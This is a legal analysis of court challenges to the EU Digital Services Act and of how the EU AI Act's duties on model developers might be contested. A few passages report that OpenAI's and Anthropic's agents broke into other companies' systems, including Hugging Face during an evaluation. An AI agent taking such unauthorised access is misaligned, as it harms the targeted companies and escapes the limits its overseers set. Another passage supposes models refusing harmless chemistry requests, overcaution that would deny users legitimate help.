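A company usually waits for a decision addressed to it, then challenges that decision and argues that the law behind it is invalid. The two-month limit does not apply to this argument, known as a plea of illegality. If it succeeds, the judges disapply the law in that case and annul the decision. A company can also contest an EU law before a national court, which can refer the question to the Court of Justice, the higher EU court.

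The treaty allows four grounds of challenge:

1. The institution lacked the power to act.
2. It broke an essential procedural requirement.
3. The act breaches the treaties or other higher law, including the Charter.
4. The institution misused its powers.

The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice within two months and ten days, but only on points of law, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the Amazon case, *DSA* (2025).

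Challenging an EU measure in court does not suspend it. The president of the General Court can suspend the measure if the company has an arguable case, if it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment, and if its interests outweigh those on the other side.

When a company wins, the act is void and the institution must comply with the judgment. Under Article 264, however, the court can temporarily keep some or all of the act's effects in force.

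### Amazon's attempt to suspend the advertising archive

The Commission designated Amazon's online store as a very large platform in April 2023. Amazon sued and asked the court to suspend its duties to offer recommendations without profiling and to keep a public advertising archive. The archive must show each advertisement's content, who paid for it, how long it ran, which groups it targeted and how many people it reached. Each entry must stay public until a year after the advertisement last appeared.

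In September 2023 the president of the General Court refused to suspend the recommendations duty because Amazon had not shown serious and irreparable harm. He suspended publication of the advertising archive, but Amazon still had to compile it. According to the law firm William Fry, the archive would have exposed trade secrets about the strategies of Amazon's advertisers, such as the length and reach of their campaigns. Amazon also argued that damages would be pointless once competitors had seen the information.

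The Commission appealed, complaining that the president had let Amazon file a long submission on confidentiality without giving the Commission a chance to answer it (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Commission v Amazon Services Europe*, 2024). The vice-president of the Court of Justice agreed, set aside the suspension on March 27, 2024 and decided Amazon's request himself.

The judge accepted that Amazon had a serious argument and would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm. He still refused to suspend its obligation to publish an advertisement archive, because a suspension could delay the full achievement of the Digital Services Act's aims, "potentially for several years", according to The Star's *Amazon loses court fight to suspend EU tech rules' ad clause* (2024). Publishing the archive would not threaten Amazon's existence or long-term development, according to SCL's *Amazon’s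 request to suspend its obligation to make an advertisement repository*.

A company that got this far in an American speech case would usually win an injunction. Amazon instead had to publish the archive for the 20 months before the General Court ruled, and a later victory could not have made the information secret again. Pornhub and XVideos also failed to get the archive duty suspended, according to Peers.

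### Why Amazon lost

Amazon did not dispute that its store had more than 45 million users. It argued that the provision setting that threshold violated the Charter by imposing the whole set of duties on online shops.

In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), the Commission argued that Amazon could challenge the threshold but not the duties that follow from it. The General Court of the European Union rejected this objection because the threshold provision makes the duties apply. A company can therefore challenge all of these duties as soon as the Commission designates it, without first breaking a rule and waiting for a fine.

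Amazon then lost on every ground on November 19, 2025. It had argued that shops pose no systemic risk because, unlike banks, they are not interconnected in a way that lets trouble spread. The judges answered that the law covers risks to society, which a single shop can create if it reaches enough people. They also cited Amazon's own advertising rules, which banned political campaigning, religious advocacy and pictures of children cycling without helmets, as evidence that Amazon thought advertisers might try to post such things in a shop.

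The outcome depended largely on the standard of review. The judges accepted that the duties interfere with the freedom to conduct a business, because they can be costly and force a company to reorganize. But lawmakers have broad discretion over such political, economic and social choices, and a measure is unlawful only if it is "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim. It was therefore not enough for Amazon to argue that lawmakers could have chosen a less restrictive measure. Under American strict scrutiny, that argument usually succeeds against the government.

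Amazon proposed that only researchers and public authorities should see the advertising archive. The judges thought this would work less well, because consumer groups and journalists can also use the archive, for example to find advertisers promoting unsuitable products to children. They were unconvinced by Amazon's evidence that advertisers would leave. Amazon used an economic study to argue that competitors could copy a successful campaign, but the study did not define success, and its claim about copying relied on a 1953 study that might not apply to online platforms. The archive also does not reveal sales figures.

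**Business secrecy.** In EU law, the right to private life also protects a company's confidential information. According to the press release, the public archive and researchers' access to data both interfere with that right, but preventing systemic risks justifies the interference. The law limits what the archive contains. If a researcher's request would expose trade secrets, the company can ask for changes to it, and researchers must show that they can keep data confidential.

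**Freedom of expression.** The judges accepted that requiring Amazon to offer recommendations without profiling may restrict how it presents products. They found the restriction justified because lawmakers could weigh a shop's commercial expression against consumer protection. A social network might have a stronger claim, since its recommendations also cover news and politics, where EU courts usually give lawmakers less discretion. As summarized in the press release, Amazon's claim did not concern the duty to write risk assessments, so the objection that succeeded in California remains largely untested in Europe.

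Amazon has appealed to the Court of Justice. The Commission has also appealed, although it won, perhaps to reverse the ruling that Amazon could challenge the duties at this stage. Both appeals were pending in October 2026, according to Peers.

### Who counts as very large

Zalando, a German fashion retailer, mainly disputed how the Commission counted its users. It sells its own goods and also hosts outside sellers, but only the hosting makes it a platform under the DSA. The Commission counted all of its more than 83 million users. Zalando said that only about 30 million should count, based on the outside sellers' share of sales.

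The General Court ruled for the Commission against Zalando on September 3, 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025) explains that Zalando could not tell which users had seen information from outside sellers. When Zalando and outside sellers offered the same product, they shared one page, and customers learned who the seller was only after a step such as choosing a size. The Commission could therefore assume that all users had seen the outside sellers' information. The judges also rejected Zalando's claims that the rules were unequal, disproportionate and too uncertain. Zalando has appealed.

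A company that mixes regulated and unregulated services will need good records to dispute its user count. That could matter to OpenAI, because people use ChatGPT for much besides searching the web. OpenAI's deadline to challenge the August designation passed by about November 10. Peers does not name OpenAI among the companies that had challenged a designation by mid-October.

The most recent ruling on designation came on October 14, 2026, in a case brought by Technius, the Cypriot company behind the porn site Stripchat. The court upheld the designation (Baldari, *Il Tribunale UE conferma*, 2026). The Commission had already withdrawn it, but the judges decided the case because the company still had an interest in the outcome. Technius had challenged the user threshold and claimed that the Commission had not given adequate reasons or respected its right to be heard (InfoEUROPA, *Sentencia TGUE.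 Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión*, 2026). Article 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, joined the case on the Commission's side.

### The fee decisions: right bill, wrong legal form

The supervisory fee covers the Commission's costs of enforcing the DSA against the largest services. Each service's share depends on its number of users, and the law caps the fee at 0.05% of the provider's worldwide net income. Meta and TikTok challenged their first bills, for 2023.

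The companies counted users in different ways, and some kept their figures confidential. The Commission therefore used data from two outside firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, applied one method to every service and attached that method to each fee decision. TikTok objected that the Commission should have used the companies' own figures.

The General Court annulled the decisions on September 10, 2025. It approved the use of a common method and of outside data, but found that the Commission had put the method in the wrong kind of legal act. Two kinds matter here:

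- A **delegated act** adds general rules to a law. The Commission must consult national experts, and the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can object before the act takes effect.
- An **implementing act** applies existing rules, and Parliament and the Council have no such veto.

The DSA requires the Commission to set out its detailed method for calculating supervisory fees in a delegated act. In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the EU General Court called counting users an "essential and indispensable element" of that method. The Commission had instead attached a general method to individual implementing decisions, avoiding the checks that Parliament and the Council could have applied.

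The companies still owed the money because the DSA itself imposes the fee, and the judges found no error in that obligation. TikTok asked the judges to let the annulment take effect immediately, but they kept the decisions in force. They reasoned that an immediate refund could leave the Commission without funds for supervision, while the companies would remain liable in principle. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), the Commission has up to 12 months from the day the judgments become final to adopt a proper method.

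The judges accepted that the Commission could use a common method, but in TikTok's case they did not rule on claims that the method it chose treated platforms unequally or that the Commission had not heard the company properly. The Commission's statement that the court had confirmed its method was sound, reported in The Star's *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate* (2025), therefore goes too far.

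The Commission appealed in the Meta case on November 20, 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*), and also in the TikTok case (MLex, *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission*, 2026). The appeals postpone the start of the 12-month period. In February 2026, Meta sued over its 2025 fee (MLex, *Meta goes to EU court again*).

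### X's challenge to its fine

Elon Musk's X has brought the first case about whether a company broke the DSA's rules. On December 5, 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million, after proceedings that Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, dates back to December 2023. Brussels Signal's *Musk’s X to challenge €120 million DSA fine in top European court* (2026) gives the reported breakdown:

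| Alleged breach | Share of the fine |
|---|---|
| The paid blue checkmark misled users about whether accounts were authentic | €45 million |
| The advertising archive lacked required details | €35 million |
| X restricted researchers' access to public data | €40 million |

Musk, X and xAI Holdings each sued over the fine on February 16, 2026, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. If the Commission notified them on the day it announced the fine, that was the last day they could sue, because the deadline would have fallen on a Sunday and so moved to Monday. X complained of an incomplete investigation and "prosecutorial bias", Gript reports.

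In September the US Justice Department applied to support X in the case. A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU was enforcing its law "objectively, transparently and with a solid case" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Unlike EU member states, which have an automatic right to join, the United States has to show an interest in the result. Even then, it could only support X's request, not add its own demands.

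The Amazon ruling makes it hard for X to argue that the archive duty is invalid, but X can still argue that the Commission misread the duty, lacked evidence or treated X unfairly. The broad discretion that protected the lawmakers in Amazon's case does not settle any of those points. The DSA also lets EU judges reassess a fine themselves and cancel, reduce or increase it. The checkmark finding may be the easiest to contest, because it depends on what users understood the mark to mean. The other two findings depend mainly on what X's tools provided.

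If the case takes as long as Amazon's did, the General Court will rule in about mid-2028.

None of the three breaches concerns X's risk assessments, and no EU court appears to have decided whether a company's assessment was good enough. Companies published another round of assessments and audits at the end of 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes them as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. The first ruling may come if the Commission finalizes its preliminary finding that the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook breaks the DSA and Meta sues.

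### Does the substance survive while the procedure fails?

| Case | Main argument | General Court | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zalando | The Commission counted too many users | Dismissed, September 2025 | Zalando appealed |
| Meta and TikTok | The Commission set the fee unlawfully | Annulled, September 2025; effects kept | Commission appealed |
| Amazon | The duties violate fundamental rights | Dismissed, November 2025 | Both sides appealed |
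| Stripchat | Unlawful threshold and unfair procedure | Dismissed, October 2026 | Time to appeal still running in early December |
| X | The Commission conducted a flawed investigation | Pending | The US applied to intervene |

Challenges to the substance of the Digital Services Act (DSA) have all failed. Stripchat's complaints about the duty to give reasons and the right to be heard also failed. Meta and TikTok won on a narrower point, that the Commission had used a power in a form the DSA did not allow.

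The difference probably comes from how closely judges review each kind of claim. When a company argues that lawmakers chose a bad rule, the judges intervene only if the choice was manifestly wrong. When it argues that the Commission went beyond what lawmakers authorized, they interpret the law themselves and owe the Commission little deference. A company therefore has better odds against the Commission's additions to a law than against the law itself. But there are few rulings so far, and the Court of Justice has not yet decided any of the appeals.

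A company that wins because of a formal error may also gain little, since the Commission can usually correct the error and adopt the decision again, as it now has to do with the fees. If X won only because of a procedural flaw, the Commission could repeat the flawed step and fine it again, provided the legal time limit for penalties had not run out.

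## The EU AI Act's exposure to challenge

No company or member state appears to have asked an EU court to annul the AI Act, the accompanying Code of Practice, or any of the Commission's first requests to AI developers. The few cases that mention the Act concern its interpretation, not its validity. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, identified two, both from the Sofia District Court and about Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with AI.

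One case is between a Bulgarian phone company and a customer. The judge sent the Court of Justice 17 questions, including whether a court may demand the source code behind an automated invoice (Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025)). The other case concerns an expert witness who used software to prepare a report in a dispute between two insurers. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists it as pending. In December 2025 the Court of Justice rejected another request from the same Sofia court as manifestly inadmissible because the judge had not supplied enough information (Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026)).

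### What the Act requires of model developers

Article 53 of the Act applies to "general-purpose" AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Every company that puts one on the EU market must:

- document how it trained and tested the model, and give regulators the documents on request;
- give companies that build products on the model the information they need;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
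- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, following a template from the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these rules.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American frontier laws. The Commission can also designate other models. The developer must test the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behavior, and must assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model from theft and cyberattack. Unlike California's law, the Act does not require the developer to publish its risk assessment.

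These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can demand information, test a model directly, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

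In July 2026 EU lawmakers amended the Act but left Articles 53 and 55 unchanged. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) mainly postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also gave the AI Office sole authority over most AI products that companies build on their own models, and banned AI systems that make nude images of real people without their consent.

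The AI Office sent its first requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). By October the office was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had broken into other companies' systems (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Formal investigations could open in December, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

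### How a company can still sue

The deadline for a direct action passed in early October 2024 for the original Act and in October 2026 for the amendments. Few companies could have brought either action, because the General Court still strictly applies the *Plaumann* test of individual concern. For that reason, it refused in February 2025 to hear ethanol producers who objected to an EU rule on biofuel emissions (EU General Court's *Case T-1165/23* (2025)). In January 2026 it turned away a company that objected to new tax rules for short-term rental platforms (EU General Court's *Nomad Stays Co v Council of the European Union* (2026)). OpenAI would have faced the same problem, since the model duties apply to anyone who trains a large enough model.

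| Target | Direct action by a company | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| The Act and its amendments | Too late | Reference from a national court; plea of illegality |
| A Commission rule that changes the Act's details, such as the computing threshold | Within the deadline, if the rule affects the company directly and needs no further measures | Same |
| A fine, order or designation addressed to the company | Within the deadline | Usually none |
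| Guidelines | No | Reference from a national court; plea of illegality |
| The Code of Practice | Almost certainly not | Dispute its use in a case about a fine or order |

A challenge to the Act would most likely begin with a fine or order. The company could contest that decision and add a plea of illegality against the part of the Act behind it, as Amazon did under the Digital Services Act. A company that misses the two-month deadline cannot easily challenge the decision later, because *TWD Textilwerke Deggendorf* (1994) bars a party that clearly could have challenged a decision in the EU courts from attacking it through a national court.

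A party to a national case could challenge the Act's validity at any time. Suppose a publisher sues a developer for ignoring its refusal to let AI companies copy its articles, and the developer replies that Article 53 is invalid. The Court of Justice held in *Foto-Frost* (1987) that national courts may not declare an EU law invalid, so the judge must refer the question to the Court of Justice if the objection seems well founded. Unlike a successful plea of illegality, a ruling of invalidity would extend beyond the two parties, because every other court in the EU could treat the provision as void.

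The AI Office's requests for information could also produce an early case. The Office called its August letters "simple" requests. In EU competition law, a company need not answer a simple request, so it cannot ask a court to annul one. The 2026 amendments copy the distinction between simple and binding requests for investigations of AI products. But for models, Article 101 of the Act allows fines for failing to comply with a request, so a developer could argue that even a simple request is binding and therefore open to challenge.

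Competition cases also suggest what the developer would argue. In *Orkem* (1989), the Court of Justice held that a company must hand over facts and documents but need not answer questions that would make it admit an infringement. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), the Court annulled a long questionnaire because the Commission had explained its suspicions too vaguely. Either argument could delay an investigation without threatening the Act's validity.

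### Can anyone challenge the Code of Practice or the guidelines?

The Commission published the Code in July 2025 to show developers one way of meeting their duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models (SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025)). Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show that it complies in some other way (Agence Europe's *‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’ unveiled in extremis by European Commission*). Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Computer & Communications Industry Association called the Code a "disproportionate burden" (IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025)).

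The EU courts annul only acts with binding legal effects, so the association would almost certainly fail if it asked them to annul the Code. In *Belgium v Commission* (2018), the Court of Justice refused to review a Commission recommendation on online gambling for this reason. The original AI Act let the Commission give a code "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act, which a company might have challenged. The 2026 amendments removed that power. Their preamble says that codes have "limited legal effect" and that following one does not create a presumption that a company complies with the law.

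A company that hasn't signed the Code can still object to how the Commission uses it. If the AI Office fined Meta only for departing from a measure in the Code, Meta could argue that the Act does not require that measure. But the Act itself requires Meta to show that it complies by other means, so Meta would have to challenge the Act to escape that burden.

The Commission has also published guidelines on which companies and models the duties cover. Nobody can sue to annul them either, but courts can still review them. In *Fédération bancaire française* (2021), the Court of Justice examined non-binding guidelines for banks because a French court had asked whether they were valid. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), it let companies that the Commission had fined dispute the legality of the Commission's guidelines on setting fines.

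The template for the training-data summary is a better target for a challenge, because Article 53 requires companies to follow it. Developers must list the main web domains from which they collected text, roughly the top tenth by volume, which is more than California's AB 2013 expressly requires. A developer could argue that the template is a binding rule in the wrong legal form, the defect that led to the annulment of the Commission's fee decisions against Meta and TikTok. The Commission would have a good answer, because lawmakers told the AI Office to write the template.

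### Did the EU have the power to pass the Act?

The EU can legislate only where the treaties allow it, and they give it no general power over technology or public safety. The Act's duties on AI models rest on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which lets lawmakers replace differing national rules to improve the single market. The Act also relies on Article 16, which covers personal data, for its limits on police use of AI.

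Article 114 has failed as a legal basis before. In *Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), the Court of Justice annulled a 1998 directive that banned almost all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. It held that the EU's power to pass single-market laws is not a general power to regulate, and that differences between national laws do not by themselves justify using that power. Banning tobacco advertising on posters, parasols and ashtrays in hotels did nothing to help trade between countries, and the directive did not guarantee that magazines that complied with it could circulate freely.

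The tobacco industry lost a similar argument in *Philip Morris Brands* (2016) against a directive that banned menthol cigarettes and required large health warnings. National rules on cigarettes already differed or were likely to, and cigarettes are traded across borders, so common rules removed real obstacles to trade. The Court accepted that lawmakers may prevent obstacles that are likely to appear, and that protecting health can be a decisive reason for their choices.

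The AI Act's duties on model developers look much more like the cigarette rules. Developers sell the same model throughout the EU, and the duties apply only when a model is put on that market. Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, so they had reason to expect national regulators to take different approaches.

The systemic-risk duties are easier to attack, because no member state had its own law on catastrophic AI risk for the EU to harmonize. A challenge to the EU's power to pass them would still probably fail. Even if a challenger argued that lawmakers simply wanted safer models, that motive is lawful if the rules also prevent likely obstacles to trade, and governments worried about dangerous models could well have created such obstacles by imposing their own tests.

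A developer might do better to argue from the limits of Article 114 that the Act should be read narrowly. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the summer's agent incidents at all. The Act exempts research and testing before a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. If the agents ran on an unreleased model, OpenAI could argue that its duties had not begun. The Commission could answer that a developer must manage risks over a model's whole life, and that OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU under the Act, as Euractiv noted. A ruling for OpenAI would leave the Act valid but prevent the Commission from applying it to much internal testing.

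### Proportionality and fundamental rights

EU judges usually uphold a law unless it is "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim, and Amazon lost under that standard. They also let lawmakers act before the science is settled. In *Pillbox 38* (2016), an e-cigarette seller argued that there was too little evidence of harm to justify new safety and reporting rules, but the Court of Justice upheld them as a precaution against potential risks. The same reasoning would apply to AI developers who dispute the likelihood of a catastrophe, whereas doubt about a risk helps companies in American compelled-speech cases.

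The Court reviews a law much more strictly when the law seriously invades privacy. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down a directive that made telecom companies keep records of everyone's calls, messages and locations for between six months and two years. The directive applied even to people with no link to crime and did not adequately limit who could see the records. The model duties do not order mass collection of personal data for the state, so this precedent is of little help to developers. It would matter more if the Commission required AI companies to store all users' conversations to detect misuse.

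*WM and Sovim* (2022) is closer, because it concerned publication. EU anti-money-laundering rules had opened national registers of companies' real owners to any member of the public. The Court held that this went further than necessary. Journalists and campaigners with a legitimate interest could still have access, and the difficulty of defining "legitimate interest" did not justify opening the registers to everyone. A developer could argue that only researchers and copyright owners need the training-data summary. But the registers exposed the finances of named individuals, while the summary describes a company's product in general terms. In Amazon's case, the General Court rejected a similar proposal to limit who could see the advertising archive.

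Whether a developer must publish information or only report it to regulators matters more in Europe than in California, where a requirement to report on harm to children failed in court even though the reports were confidential. The EU courts in Luxembourg treat a confidential report as less intrusive and so easier to justify, and the AI Act keeps most of its sensitive disclosures between the developer and regulators.

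On freedom of expression, the main precedent is *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022). EU copyright law makes large platforms use their best efforts to keep protected works offline, which in practice requires automatic filters. Poland argued that the filters would block lawful posts. The Court agreed that the rule restricted expression but upheld it, reading the law to forbid filters that cannot adequately tell lawful material from unlawful. The Court would probably treat the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risk the same way. If developers had to make models refuse harmless requests about chemistry, judges would be more likely to narrow the duty than to annul it.

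The EU's ban on nudification, which took effect on December 2, 2026, covers only realistic images that reveal intimate parts or show sexual activity, and exempts images to which the person has consented. A general-purpose tool breaks the ban only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and its provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Of these protections, Minnesota's law has only the realism test. The EU drafters defended the ban's limits on expression and business in the preamble as "closely tailored".

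The duties on general-purpose models may be most open to challenge over how lawmakers adopted them. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on these models, and Parliament and the Council added one during negotiations, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) recounts. The Commission's original impact assessment therefore did not cover these duties.

In 2024, the Court annulled a road transport rule, also added during negotiations, that required trucks to return to base every eight weeks. Parliament and the Council could not show that they had enough information to judge its effects. But lawmakers can rely on evidence other than a formal impact assessment, as the Court held in *Czech Republic v Parliament and Council* (2019). By 2024, the AI Act's lawmakers could point to published model tests and to safety measures that leading developers had already promised to take. A challenge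 on this ground would probably fail, but it would force the institutions to produce their evidence.

### National courts and regulators' orders against AI companies

The most important European ruling on a penalty for a generative AI company came from Rome, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. In March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT and began investigating. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. It said OpenAI had not reported the breach, had not identified a legal basis for training on personal data and had no system to check users' ages. This was the only final GDPR enforcement decision on generative AI in Europe, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative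 AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

Judge Damiana Colla annulled the Garante's whole decision against OpenAI on March 18, 2026. OpenAI had raised ten grounds, and she decided only one, ruling that the Garante no longer had authority over the case (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR, a company with a main or only base in the EU answers mainly to the regulator in the country where that base is. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, but Ireland's regulator recognized its Dublin subsidiary as its EU base on February 15, 2024, about three weeks after the Garante formally charged the company.

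The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before that date, and it had sent only the continuing ones to Ireland. Colla disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU privacy regulators, under which a pending case moves to the new lead regulator unless there is already a final decision. She also thought the Garante's approach would split cases between regulators and require a judge to classify the breach before deciding who could punish it.

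The ruling does not clear OpenAI of the alleged breaches, but it shows that a non-binding document can decide a case, since Colla called the opinion "soft law" but treated it as authoritative guidance. A national judge could give similar weight to the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act. The Rome court was also more willing than the EU courts to grant interim relief. In March 2025 it had suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount.

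Other cases against AI companies have also settled few substantive legal questions. In 2024 Ireland's regulator asked the High Court in Dublin to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' posts. X agreed not to use the disputed data, and the case ended without a ruling. In Britain, a tribunal canceled a £7.5 million privacy fine on the facial-recognition company Clearview AI in 2023, ruling that the regulator lacked jurisdiction. A higher tribunal reversed that decision in 2025.

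The AI Act leaves less room for this kind of dispute over models because only the Commission can enforce the Act's duties for models. The 2026 amendments extend its sole authority to products such as ChatGPT that a company builds on its own model, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. A national regulator that fined OpenAI over ChatGPT under the AI Act would therefore risk losing, as the Garante did. National authorities still supervise most AI products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, and they enforce the GDPR against all these companies.
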